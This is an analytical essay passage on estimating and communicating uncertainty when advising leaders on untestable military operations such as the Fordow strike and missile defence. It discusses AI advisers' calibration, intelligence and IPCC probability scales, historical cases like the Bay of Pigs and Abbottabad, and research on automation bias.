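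Estimating the uncertainty in measurements of the speed of light should have been easy, because the speed doesn't change when somebody measures it and the physicists were experts who could repeat their experiments. Their ranges covered the sources of error they knew about, but were wrong mostly because of sources they didn't know about. An estimate for a strike also has unknown sources of error, and an enemy may try to add more.

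Ord and colleagues describe a larger mistake by engineers. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. The designers understood the theory, knew the stakes and ran the test with great care, but their model left out reactions involving lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy.

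NASA managers' estimate of the Space Shuttle's reliability is a well-known example of overconfidence. After the Challenger accident in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while engineers put it closer to one in 100. The shuttles flew 135 times, and two were lost with their crews. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights would have been about one in a million if the managers had been right, and 39% if the engineers had been right.

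The engineers' figure was also closer to the record of earlier rockets. Feynman cited a safety officer's count of 121 failures in almost 2,900 flights, or about one in 25. The officer thought special care might reduce this to about one in 100. An adviser can likewise compare a simulated figure with the record of similar systems and ask what justifies any difference.

These cases don't give a general rate of error, since people remember the estimates that went badly wrong. The shuttle engineers were roughly right, and few people write about the many bridges that stand as their designers calculated. But bridge designers learn from thousands of earlier bridges, while a leader considering a disarming strike has no earlier strike to learn from.

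### The bombs that hit Fordow

In June 2025 the United States relied on such modelling for a real attack. The main target was Fordow, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain. The weapon was the GBU-57, a 30,000-pound (13.6-tonne) bomb that can break deep into the ground before it explodes. Gen. Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the preparations in a transcript published by the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (2025), the Pentagon agency that helped develop the bomb.

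In 2009 the agency asked one of its officers to study Fordow, and a colleague soon joined. For more than 15 years the two examined its construction, geology, ventilation shafts and equipment. The developers ran hundreds of test shots and dropped many full-scale bombs on realistic targets. Early on, according to Caine, the programme used more supercomputer time than any other user in the country.

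None of the tests could take place at Fordow. A senior official of the agency told reporters that it had built a test site rather than a copy of the plant, measured the bombs' effects there and used the results in its models, according to The War Zone's *GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator’s Results From Iran Strike Will Inform Its Future*. The official would not say how closely the site matched Fordow. The tests could show whether the models were right about how bombs break through rock, but not whether the Americans had the right picture of the rooms under the mountain.

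Before the attack, President Trump wanted to know whether the bomb would destroy Fordow. Axios' *Trump presses aides on whether bunker-buster plan to bomb Iran will work* (2025) reports that Pentagon officials said they were confident it would. But two defence officials had heard a more pessimistic assessment from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, according to The Irish Times' *Trump caution on US involvement linked to doubts about ‘bunker buster’ bomb* (2025). The agency expected that the bombs would not go deep enough to destroy the plant and would only collapse its tunnels and bury it under rubble. According to the usual figures, given in WBHM's *Why America’s giant bunker-busting bombs may have failed to reach their target*, the bomb could go down about 60 metres, and Fordow lay under nearly 90 metres of rock.

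To get deeper, the planners aimed six bombs at each of two ventilation shafts. Iran had covered the shafts with concrete a few days before, so the first bomb at each shaft had to remove the cover before the next four could go down. The sixth was a spare in case an earlier one failed, but it would not have helped if the planners were wrong about where the shafts led.

Caine reported afterwards that all 12 bombs had gone where the crews intended and exploded. He also described the damage inside, but said this assessment came from "our extensive modeling". The agency was thus estimating the damage with the same model that had predicted it. This is reasonable as a first estimate, but it doesn't test the model.

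The agency's officials were more careful on July 10. They could not say whether the bombs had reached the intended depth, and they used "success" to mean that the bombs had struck "where intended", according to *Pentagon Office That Designed Bombs for Iran Strikes* (2025). They were waiting to compare their projections with the intelligence agencies' damage assessment. The nuclear weapons expert Jeffrey Lewis had already warned that a strike can go as planned "and still fail, if the model of the facility is wrong".

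### Why the damage assessments disagreed

The Defense Intelligence Agency used little more than a day of information for its early estimate that US strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back by months (The Irish Times, 2025). It labelled the assessment "low confidence", and a senior official told Nextgov that nobody had been able to examine the sites (*US strikes didn’t fully wipe Iran nuclear program, early intel assessment says*, 2025). The White House called the assessment "flat-out wrong". Its press secretary argued that dropping 14 bombs perfectly on their targets was bound to mean "total obliteration" (Fortune, 2025). This argument treats the bombs' accuracy as proof of what they did underground.

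Other officials gave answers in between. The CIA's director said that the strikes had "severely damaged" the programme. A Pentagon spokesman said they had obliterated Iran's nuclear ambitions, and later in the same briefing estimated the setback at one to two years. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, thought that Fordow's uranium-enrichment centrifuges no longer worked, but said that "annihilated is too much", according to The Washington Post's *Pentagon details Iran bombing amid questions about scope of damage*.

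Some of these statements are compatible because they answer different questions. The centrifuges at Fordow could all be broken while Iran needed only months to enrich uranium somewhere else. *Disruption or Dismantlement*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that Iran might have needed one to three months to produce enough material for one weapon if it still had access to its whole stockpile of enriched uranium and had spare centrifuges elsewhere. If the attack had destroyed or buried the more highly enriched part of the stockpile, Iran might have needed at least six to twelve months. The length of the delay could therefore depend on what happened to the uranium, regardless of the damage to the buildings.

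CSIS also suggests that the agencies relied on different evidence. Israel reportedly had agents on the ground, while the Americans and the IAEA may have given more weight to satellite images and seismic data. The Israelis seem to have assumed that Iran would abandon the bombed sites, while the Americans seem to have assumed that it would repair them.

It is still unclear how well the modellers predicted the damage. In March 2026 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told senators in writing that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment capacity, but at the hearing she spoke of "severe damage", according to Al-Monitor (2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that Iran had still not let inspectors into the bombed sites by November 19, 2026. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report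 says* (2026) describes the bombed enrichment plants as "destroyed or badly damaged".

Suppose an AI adviser had given three forecasts before the attack: a 95% chance that the bombs would hit their aim points, an 80% chance that they would wreck the underground halls, and a 60% chance that they would delay an Iranian bomb by at least a year. On the public evidence, its developers could now firmly score only the first. If they counted all three as successes because the operation "worked", they would reward the adviser for two predictions that nobody had checked.

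DOT&E's *Massive Ordnance Penetrator (MOP) Modification*, its entry for the 2025 fiscal year, calls the June attack a successful use of the weapon and cites Caine's statement that all 14 bombs, including two dropped on another site, functioned as intended. In July 2025, DOT&E ended its oversight of the programme to upgrade the bomb with a "smart fuze", meant to make it effective when planners know less about the target. The fuze would make errors in the target model matter less, but its testing was incomplete. A year earlier, DOT&E had reported that the Air Force had not fully funded the final full-scale tests, and that the Pentagon had few places to build realistic underground targets.

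### Language models as enemies and umpires

A simulation of a strike needs models of rock and explosives, and also a rule for whether the enemy decides to spread out its launchers, fire them or give in. Planners can write the rule themselves, ask officers to play the enemy in a wargame, or give that role to a language model, which can play thousands of games at little cost.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) reviews several experiments in which AI models acted as players. In wargames among invented countries, Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern. Lamparth and colleagues found that models' choices in a game about a US–China crisis could be more aggressive than those of national security experts. In Payne's simulated crises between nuclear powers, the norm against using nuclear weapons did not hold the models back.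 Touchent found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese instead of English. In other experiments, rewording the prompt or running it again changed the decision.

A real enemy's choice wouldn't depend on the language of an American planner's prompt, so at least some of the variation is error. This doesn't prove that the models are worse than human players at predicting a real enemy. American experts may also misjudge how a North Korean leader would act, and nobody can check the models' predictions or the experts' against a nuclear war.

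An error in how the simulation models the enemy can greatly change the estimated chance of success. Suppose a strike has a 98% chance of success if the enemy keeps its launchers in place and a 38% chance if it disperses them first. If the simulated enemy disperses them in 5% of the games, the strike succeeds in 95% of the games. If the real enemy would disperse them 25% of the time, the strike's actual chance is only 83%. An overly aggressive simulated enemy could mislead the leader in either direction. It might fire its missiles early, making the strike look less likely to succeed, or seem so likely to attack anyway that waiting looks too dangerous.

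Many wargames also need an umpire to decide what each move achieves. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) tested language models in this role on 378 actions from nine games of a scripted exercise about AI agents that broke into a company's servers. Players claimed a chance of success for each action, the umpire set a target number, and a 20-sided die roll decided the result. Epstein kept the rolls fixed and changed only the umpire. In one case, a player claimed a 60% chance and the die showed 10. The action succeeded under the published rules but failed when Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro set the target.

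Epstein then had the same models judge the same actions again. The table gives the share of outcomes that changed.

| How the umpire set the target | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted a target from the rulebook | 2.9% | 6.1% |
| Chose a target freely | 15.9% | 13.5% |

If Opus judged a game of 42 actions a second time, about one outcome would change under the stricter method and about seven under the freer one. Totals can hide such changes. A panel of four models reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but most of the reversals cancelled out, so the number of successes rose by only eight. A leader who looked only at the overall success rate would have seen little difference between the rulebook and the panel, even if a crucial move had succeeded under one and failed under the other. The amount of disagreement within the panel also did not indicate which rulings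 were fragile.

Epstein measured only how stable the rulings were, because nobody knew the correct ones. A consistent bias would not have shown up. The rulebook produced the same ruling every time, but the average chance of success it assigned to the actions was 74%, compared with the 59% the players had claimed. Tying an umpire to a rulebook therefore makes rulings much more consistent, but also carries over any mistake in the rules.

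A planning staff could easily use one language model as the enemy, the umpire and the adviser. If the model overrates surprise attacks, it might play an enemy that reacts too slowly, rule that the attack succeeded, and then rate the result as plausible. An adviser trained on such outcomes would learn the same mistake. Using different models for the three roles would help somewhat. Having people play the enemy in some of the games would help more, because the staff could then compare the results. If the strike succeeded in 95% of the games against the model and 70% of those against officers, the adviser would have good reason to lower its 80% estimate that the simulation is sound. At 60%, with the other numbers unchanged, the strike's chance of success would be 73%.

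## Stating likelihood and confidence in the estimate

After correcting a simulation's figure, an adviser still has to explain the result to the leader, who needs more than a single probability. Likelihood is the stated probability that something will happen, such as a 73% chance that a strike succeeds. Confidence in the estimate describes how good the evidence for that probability is and how far new evidence could move it.

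Suppose an adviser gives each of two types of missile a 60% chance of hitting a target. Crews have fired the first type 1,000 times and hit 600 times. Nobody has ever fired the second type, so its 60% comes from engineers' experience with other missiles. Ten misses in a row would lower the first figure only to 59.4%. If the engineers' experience is worth about as much as five trials with three hits, the same ten misses would lower the second to 20%.

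A leader who has to fire one missile today has no reason to prefer either type. In a salvo of 20, the untested type is the bigger gamble, because a hidden flaw would affect all 20. If there is time for a few test flights, the leader would learn much more by testing the untested type.

People use "confidence" to mean several things. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, separate three: how reliable the available evidence is, how widely reasonable people could disagree about the probability, and how far the probability might shift as information arrives. In their experiments with national security officials, each affected decisions differently. For an untestable operation, the evidence may be poor and unlikely to improve. A leader told only "low confidence" might then think it worth waiting for better evidence that probably won't come.

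A claim can also be very likely and still rest on weak evidence. In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, briefed President George W. Bush on a suspected nuclear reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. Hayden thought the reactor was obviously part of a weapons programme, but he offered that judgement with low confidence because the CIA couldn't find the programme's other parts, such as a plant to extract plutonium. Bush's policy allowed a preemptive attack only against an imminent threat, which was hard to establish on such evidence, and he decided not to strike. Israel bombed the site later that year.

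### Two official scales

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees American intelligence agencies, sets the rules for their analysts in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The National Intelligence University traces the directive's first version, from 2007, to a law that Congress passed after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, which had used confidence language without explaining it. Technical amendments since 2015 have changed matters such as annual training but not the scale of probability words.

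The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, has a similar scale, which Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. The panel kept this guidance for its sixth assessment, completed in 2023.

| US intelligence term | Probability | Climate panel term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
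| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |

An event with a 60% probability is "likely" to an intelligence analyst and "about as likely as not" to a climate scientist. A language model has probably learned from both kinds of document, so a leader can't be sure what "likely" means in its answer unless the answer also includes a number. Dhami (2018) warns that even intelligence analysts may not use the words as their agencies advise.

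The words are also too coarse for a disarming strike. "Almost certain" covers 95% to 99%, so it would describe two plans with very different prospects. In the earlier example of 100 targets with independent failures, a 99% chance of destroying each target gave a 37% chance of destroying them all, but a 95% chance would give only 0.6%.

ODNI handles confidence differently from the climate panel. It asks analysts to explain the basis for their confidence, including their assumptions and gaps in their knowledge, and to name signs that would change the judgement. It forbids them to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Otherwise, a leader who read "we have high confidence that the strike is likely to succeed" might take the two phrases together to mean something like 95%.

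Under the climate panel's guidance, authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high. They combine these ratings into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high, which readers should not interpret as probabilities. Authors should normally state the probability of an event only if their confidence is high or very high. If they don't understand the processes involved, they should describe the evidence and explain what the answer depends on. They may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

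Under the panel's rules, an adviser would often give no probability for a disarming strike, because the evidence is too thin. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements merely to reduce the risk of being wrong. ODNI's rule suits a leader better, because a leader has to decide whether to order the strike, while a climate report can leave a question open. The panel also has a useful rule that authors must describe the evidence and reasoning behind each main finding in a "traceable account". If an adviser gave such an account with its number, the leader's staff could see where the number came from.

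Even people who use the two scales find it hard to keep them separate. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey of IPCC authors. Respondents read a wider range of probabilities into a likelihood term when it came with "medium confidence" than when it came with "high confidence". Widening the range is a sensible reaction to weaker evidence, but the guidance defines each term by one fixed range.

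### A "fair chance" at the Bay of Pigs

Early in 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, reviewed a CIA plan to land about 1,500 Cuban exiles in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro. Their memorandum, in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961–1963, Volume X, Cuba*, gave the plan "a fair chance of ultimate success". Brig. Gen. David Gray, who led the review, later told the journalist Peter Wyden that the reviewers had put the chance at about 30%. They had expected readers to understand "fair" as "not too good".

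President Kennedy approved the landing, and Cuban forces defeated the exiles within three days. Under today's scale, the Chiefs would have had to call success "unlikely". Kennedy might still have gone ahead, since the CIA was more optimistic and cancelling the plan would have been politically damaging, but he would have known what the reviewers thought.

The number alone would not have been enough. The Chiefs wrote that success would depend on a sizeable popular uprising or substantial follow-on forces, and that their view of the exiles' fighting ability relied on second- and third-hand reports. The CIA's inspector general later found that the agency had no intelligence that significant numbers of Cubans would join the invaders, according to the National Security Archive (2026), so the estimate depended on a condition that nobody had good reason to expect. The reviewers had also considered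 a landing near the town of Trinidad, which the planners later moved to the Bay of Pigs, so even a clear "30%" would have described a different operation.

It was also unclear what "success" meant. According to a chronology from the A-Mark Foundation, the Chiefs added in the same sentence that even a disappointing result could contribute to Castro's eventual overthrow. This made the estimate almost impossible to prove wrong.

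Critics of hedging say it protects the adviser rather than the leader, and the memorandum fits that complaint. After the defeat, the Chiefs could point to their caveats, but Kennedy had received no clear advice about what to do if the conditions weren't met. In *War and Chance*, Friedman (2019) argues that foreign policy officials often avoid assessing uncertainty and make worse decisions as a result. An AI adviser has no career to protect, but its developers may protect themselves by training it to add disclaimers.

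Deleting the caveats would have made the memorandum worse. A caveat helps a leader if it states a condition, the chance that the condition holds, and what follows if it doesn't. "Success depends on political factors" would have met this standard if it had read "Without an uprising, the landing will almost certainly fail, and there is no evidence that one will occur." The Chiefs made one useful proposal, to send a team of officers to evaluate the exiles independently.

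### From 40% to 95% in Abbottabad

At a meeting in March 2011, before the bin Laden raid, President Obama's advisers discussed whether bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) collects accounts of what they told him. The leader of the CIA team said 95%, the agency's deputy director for intelligence said 60%, and most of the others said about 80%. A "red team", told to be sceptical of the evidence, said 40%, or 30% in some accounts. Obama complained of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" and settled on roughly even odds.

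Friedman and Zeckhauser think President Obama's 50% estimate that bin Laden was in the compound was too low for the evidence he had. The average of the four estimates, 40%, 60%, 80% and 95%, is 69%. The red team's 40% deserved less weight because its job was to doubt, and leaving it out raises the average to 78%. The team leader, who gave 95%, may have been too attached to the lead. Leaving out both extremes gives 70%, so all three averages are well above 50%. In a 2014 KUNC interview, *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words*, Friedman recommended giving the president a weighted average and a separate, clear statement of confidence.

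Averaging is reasonable only if the advisers have the same evidence, as Obama's probably did. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe two analysts who both start by giving a war a 5% chance. One learns that a country is secretly importing weapons and goes up to 30%. The other learns that its air force is holding unannounced exercises and goes up to 40%. Averaging would give 35%, but each analyst has evidence that the other lacks. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds multiply:

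(1/19) × 8.1 × 12.7 ≈ 5.4, or a probability of about 84%

Here 1/19 is 5% expressed as odds, and 8.1 and 12.7 are the factors by which each analyst's evidence raised them. An AI adviser that merges reports from several agencies therefore has to find out which reports share sources. Its estimate will be too low if it averages reports based on separate evidence, and too high if it multiplies the factors from reports that rely on the same informer.

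Friedman and Zeckhauser also argue that a range always implies a single number for someone choosing what to do. If 40% and 80% are equally plausible, a leader should act as if the chance were 60%. This is the strict Bayesian view, which defenders of imprecise probabilities reject. But Obama's advisers used a spread of numbers to express both how likely bin Laden was to be there and how unsure they were, and he couldn't separate the two.

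Friedman and Zeckhauser propose that analysts express confidence by stating how far an estimate could move within a certain time, which they call its responsiveness. They give three invented examples, each starting with an estimate of 70%.

| New evidence within a month | Possible estimates at the end of it |
|---|---|
| None | 60%, 70% or 80%, equally likely |
| Some | 0% (5% chance), 50% (20% chance) or 80% (75% chance) |
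| Possibly decisive | 0% (15% chance), 70% (50% chance) or 100% (35% chance) |

The possible estimates in each row must average 70%, because analysts who expected their estimate to rise should have raised it already. The leader considered earlier, who would act only above 80%, would have no reason to wait in the first two cases. In the third, there is a 35% chance that the evidence will justify going ahead. Analysts can describe responsiveness this way even for an operation that nobody can test in full, since satellites and informers may still provide information about it.

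### How people react to numbers and ranges

Many intelligence officers have resisted giving percentages because a number can suggest knowledge that nobody has. A 2007 American estimate on Iraq said that numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". In 2015, the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone using percentages to express likelihood.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested whether numbers have this effect. They gave 208 national security officials, mostly military officers, three invented decisions about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces fighting insurgents. Some officials read the chances in words and others in percentages. Another 199 officials considered only the hostage rescue, and 1,458 members of the public considered all three decisions. Everyone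 used seven-point scales to rate their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information.

Stating likelihood in numbers instead of words did not make any group more willing to take risky action. Among the 199 officials, average support for the rescue was lower with numbers than with words (4.5 compared with 5.3), and support for waiting was higher (4.1 compared with 3.1). Members of the public were also more cautious when given numbers. Among the 208 officials, numbers made no significant difference to support for action overall.

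Some of this caution may have come from how the experimenters converted words into numbers. They turned "unlikely" into 35% for the risk of harming civilians, but an earlier review they cite of how people interpret such words puts "unlikely" at 16%. Officials who read "unlikely" may have imagined a safer mission than those who read "35%". If so, the experiment shows that readers may take a word to mean a much lower risk than the writer intended, but not that numbers make people more careful in general.

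In the second experiment, 208 officials and 1,561 members of the public answered 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Half gave their estimates as percentages and half chose among seven phrases. The experimenters converted both kinds of answer to a common scale and calculated Brier scores. The officials who used numbers scored 14% worse than those who used phrases, mainly because they gave more extreme answers. Among the better half of forecasters, the difference was not significant.

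Numbers therefore seem safer for the leader who reads an estimate than for an untrained person who makes one. Training may help the person making the estimate. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) found that two minutes of training significantly improved how national security officials judged uncertainty.

Leaders might also trust an adviser less if it admits uncertainty. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments with a total of 5,780 people, one of them run on the BBC News website. Participants read facts on subjects such as unemployment and migration. Some saw a single number, others saw the number with a range, and others saw it with a remark that it was uncertain. Participants noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. They were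 members of the public reading about existing facts, so a president in a crisis might react differently. Still, the results suggest that stating a range reduces trust in an adviser only a little, and less than adding a vague warning does.

They are also some evidence against the objection that people ignore ranges. But a leader may remember only the end of the range that favours a preferred plan. An adviser can make this harder by saying what would make each end correct. For example, "95% if the decoys don't work, and close to zero if they do" is harder to reduce to "up to 95%" than "between 50% and 95%" is.

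The climate panel's guidance also suggests stating the chances of both the good and the bad outcome, because a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving. Officials who would approve a strike with "a 90% chance of success" might hesitate if the same strike were described as having "a one in ten chance of nuclear retaliation".

### Matching a language model's hedges to its accuracy

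Language models rarely use words such as "probably" unless a prompt asks them to express doubt, and they often sound certain when they are wrong. In 2025 Gabrielle Liu and colleagues compared how confident models sounded with how consistent their answers were when asked the same question repeatedly. They found that the two usually matched poorly, so a model could sound sure every time while giving different answers.

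Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, correct the words after a model has written its answer. Suppose a model writes that a treaty "certainly dates from 1987". Their method works in four steps:

1. Other language models judge how confident the sentence sounds. They might put it at 95%, with some disagreement.
2. A formula fitted to questions with known answers adjusts this figure. If the model has been right only 70% of the time when it sounded 95% sure, the formula lowers 95% to about 70%.
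3. The program searches a list of phrases for those that readers would take to mean about 70%, with a similar amount of disagreement.
4. A language model rewrites the sentence with such a phrase, so that the treaty "probably dates from 1987".

Yeh and colleagues tested this on five open models and three sets of questions, and it reduced the mismatch between how confident the answers sounded and how often they were right by up to 58%. They also introduced a measure, where lower is better, that penalises a wrong answer more heavily if every reader would have taken it as confident. One group of wrong answers that clearly sounded confident scored 2.9, while a group with less confident and more ambiguous wording scored 0.5.

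The method has two main weaknesses for an adviser to a leader. The "readers" who judged the phrases were language models, and a general may understand "probably" differently. An adviser can partly avoid this problem by putting a number next to the word. The formula also has to be trained on questions with known answers, and it worked best on the same kinds of question it was trained on. It could make an adviser's "probably" more reliable for facts about treaties but not for strikes.

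### What candour could tell an enemy

Candour about an untested defence could also help an enemy. A government may want an enemy to believe that its missile defence works, because an enemy who expects to fail is less likely to attack. If the enemy learned that the defenders worried about decoys, it might build more decoys.

The risk that an enemy will read the adviser's answer justifies restricting access to it, but not making it less accurate. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* argues that leaders need to know how firm their evidence is "lest opponents attack unsuspected weaknesses". An enemy can test its own decoys and may already know more about them than the defender does. A leader who believes an exaggerated figure might take risks that a frank answer would have prevented.

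Governments can be vague in public and precise in private, but it takes effort to keep their public and private statements separate. The Missile Defense Agency claimed 100% accuracy in an internal memo that was not meant to deceive an enemy. An AI adviser makes the separation harder because it may learn from public statements meant as deterrence and repeat them to the leader as evidence. Its frank answers may also remain in logs that many people can read. The staff should classify the adviser's answers as carefully as the test data behind them, and tell the adviser which of its sources are public claims.

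### An answer to "Will this defence work?"

Suppose a leader asks whether a missile defence will stop a single missile if the crew fires four interceptors at it. The defence is invented, but its test record resembles GMD's since 2004. An adviser could answer like this:

> The defence will likely stop the missile. The best estimate is 78%, within a range of about 50% to 95%, which leaves roughly a one in five chance that the warhead gets through. Confidence in this estimate is low. In flight tests, 7 of 12 interceptors hit their targets, all of which used simple decoys. Crews have fired four interceptors at one missile only in simulations, and nobody has tested an interceptor against the enemy's own decoys. The estimate assumes a 20% chance that these decoys would fool an interceptor, but analysts' guesses run from 5% to 40%. The decoys are the most important shared risk, because if they fool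 one interceptor they will probably fool all four, and firing more would not help. In the worst plausible case, all four miss and the warhead destroys a city whose people stayed because they trusted the defence. In a single flight test against accurate copies of the decoys, a hit would raise the estimate to about 97% and a miss would lower it to about 61%. Twelve more hits against simple decoys would raise it only to about 80%.

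The leader's staff can check the arithmetic. If the decoys don't work and each interceptor has a 7 in 12 chance of hitting independently, the chance of at least one hit is 1 − (5/12)⁴, or 97%. Multiplying this by the 80% chance that the decoys don't work gives 78%. The ends of the range also allow for the small number of tests. The lower end assumes a 40% chance that the decoys work and a 40% hit rate for each interceptor, and the upper end assumes 5% and 75%.

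The answer follows ODNI's rules by using "likely" for 78% and stating confidence in a separate sentence. It gives the chances of both success and failure, as the climate panel recommends. Four paragraphs may be too many for a leader with ten minutes to decide, but the first can be understood on its own, and the adviser can give the rest to the staff beforehand.

An adviser could produce a bare "87%" from the same evidence by assuming a 10% chance that the decoys work, since 0.9 × 0.97 is about 87%. The leader could not know that the figure depended on this guess, or that the enemy's decoys were involved at all. On ODNI's scale, the guess would also change "likely" to "very likely".

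A leader might be willing to risk a confrontation only if the defence had a better than 80% chance of working. That leader would go ahead after hearing "87%", but after hearing the longer answer would hold back, or order the decoy test first if there was time. The test has a 47% chance of ending in a hit, and a hit would raise the estimate to 97%.

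## How decision-makers respond to an AI's stated confidence

Leaders can trust an AI adviser too much or too little even if it states its uncertainty perfectly. If the adviser estimates that a missile defence has a 78% chance of working, a leader who trusts it too much may treat that figure as settled and ignore a general who knows about new enemy decoys, while one who trusts it too little may disregard the figure and follow a hunch.

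### Relying on a machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. People with this bias may follow bad advice, or miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, cites an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people who monitored a task with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than those with no aid.

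The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it would do better. Either tendency can lead to deaths. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews in the Iraq war shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute this partly to an error in an automated aid and to crews' habit of leaving the system on its automatic settings. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

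Following a machine is no bias if the machine is usually right. Suppose an adviser answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, an officer does so 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the adviser is right is

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

The officer should therefore follow the adviser in these cases, and will still be wrong 37% of the time, so a bad decision that followed an AI's advice is weak evidence of automation bias. To show bias, a researcher has to know how accurate the adviser is, how accurate the person would be alone, and what else the person could have checked. Nobody knows how accurate the adviser is on disarming strikes, so it's hard to say how much people should rely on it.

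### Why a leader never sees the adviser proved wrong

People usually correct their trust in a machine by watching it fail. A driver whose navigation system sends them down a closed road will check the next instruction more carefully. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* similarly argues that human forecasters improve when they make many predictions and soon learn the results.

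Leaders get almost none of this correction from an untestable operation, because it produces at most one result, and officials may dispute that result, as they did after the bombing of Fordow. Even an undisputed success would teach a leader little. A leader who thought the true chance of success was equally likely to be 90% or 60% would, after one success, raise the probability of the 90% figure only from 50% to 60%.

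The leader's staff will see the adviser succeed at other work, such as summarising reports and planning supply flights. A user who has checked 200 routine answers and found them all correct could reasonably put the probability that the next one is correct at about 99.5%, using Laplace's rule. But the user may then trust the adviser's estimate for a strike nearly as much, even though it comes from different evidence. A very good record might make this worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

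A failure on routine work can also mislead users. If an adviser gets a date wrong in a summary, users may distrust its estimate about silos, even though that estimate rests on sound engineering data.

### Aircraft identification in nine countries and at West Point

Horowitz and Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, responded to advice from an AI. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they judged ten more aircraft from partly hidden pictures, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave a recommendation, and participants could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still in testing.

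In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people with a little experience of AI were the most willing to follow its advice. Horowitz and Kahn scored each participant's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. Participants with the lowest combined scores changed their answers about 20% of the time after AI advice. The rate rose to 25% in the middle of the scale and fell to 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. A minister who uses a chatbot every day but has never studied its mistakes could be among those most likely to follow its advice.

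Changing an answer wasn't always a mistake, because the advice was right about half the time. The experimenters made it correct or incorrect at random, regardless of which description of the AI participants had read. The description had little effect on how often people switched. Participants told that the AI had been extensively tested switched less than two percentage points more often than those told it was still being tested.

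In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. The table shows how often each group changed its answer.

| Adviser | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Described as extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Described as still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
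| AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |

The paper's summary tables give overall rates about twice as high for both groups, but the cadets' rate is still lower. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the description made little difference to civilians. Neither group treated the AI very differently from the human. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, civilians followed an AI's wrong advice in 9% of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias and trusted the AI more appropriately, perhaps because of their training, though they say they can't prove the cause.

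The cadets were also better at the task. They identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice, compared with 52% for the civilians, who did about as well as they would have by guessing. Advice that is right half the time would be correct in only 23% of its disagreements with the cadets, but in 48% of its disagreements with the civilians. The cadets therefore had more reason to keep their first answer, whatever they thought of AI. In addition, the civilians took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

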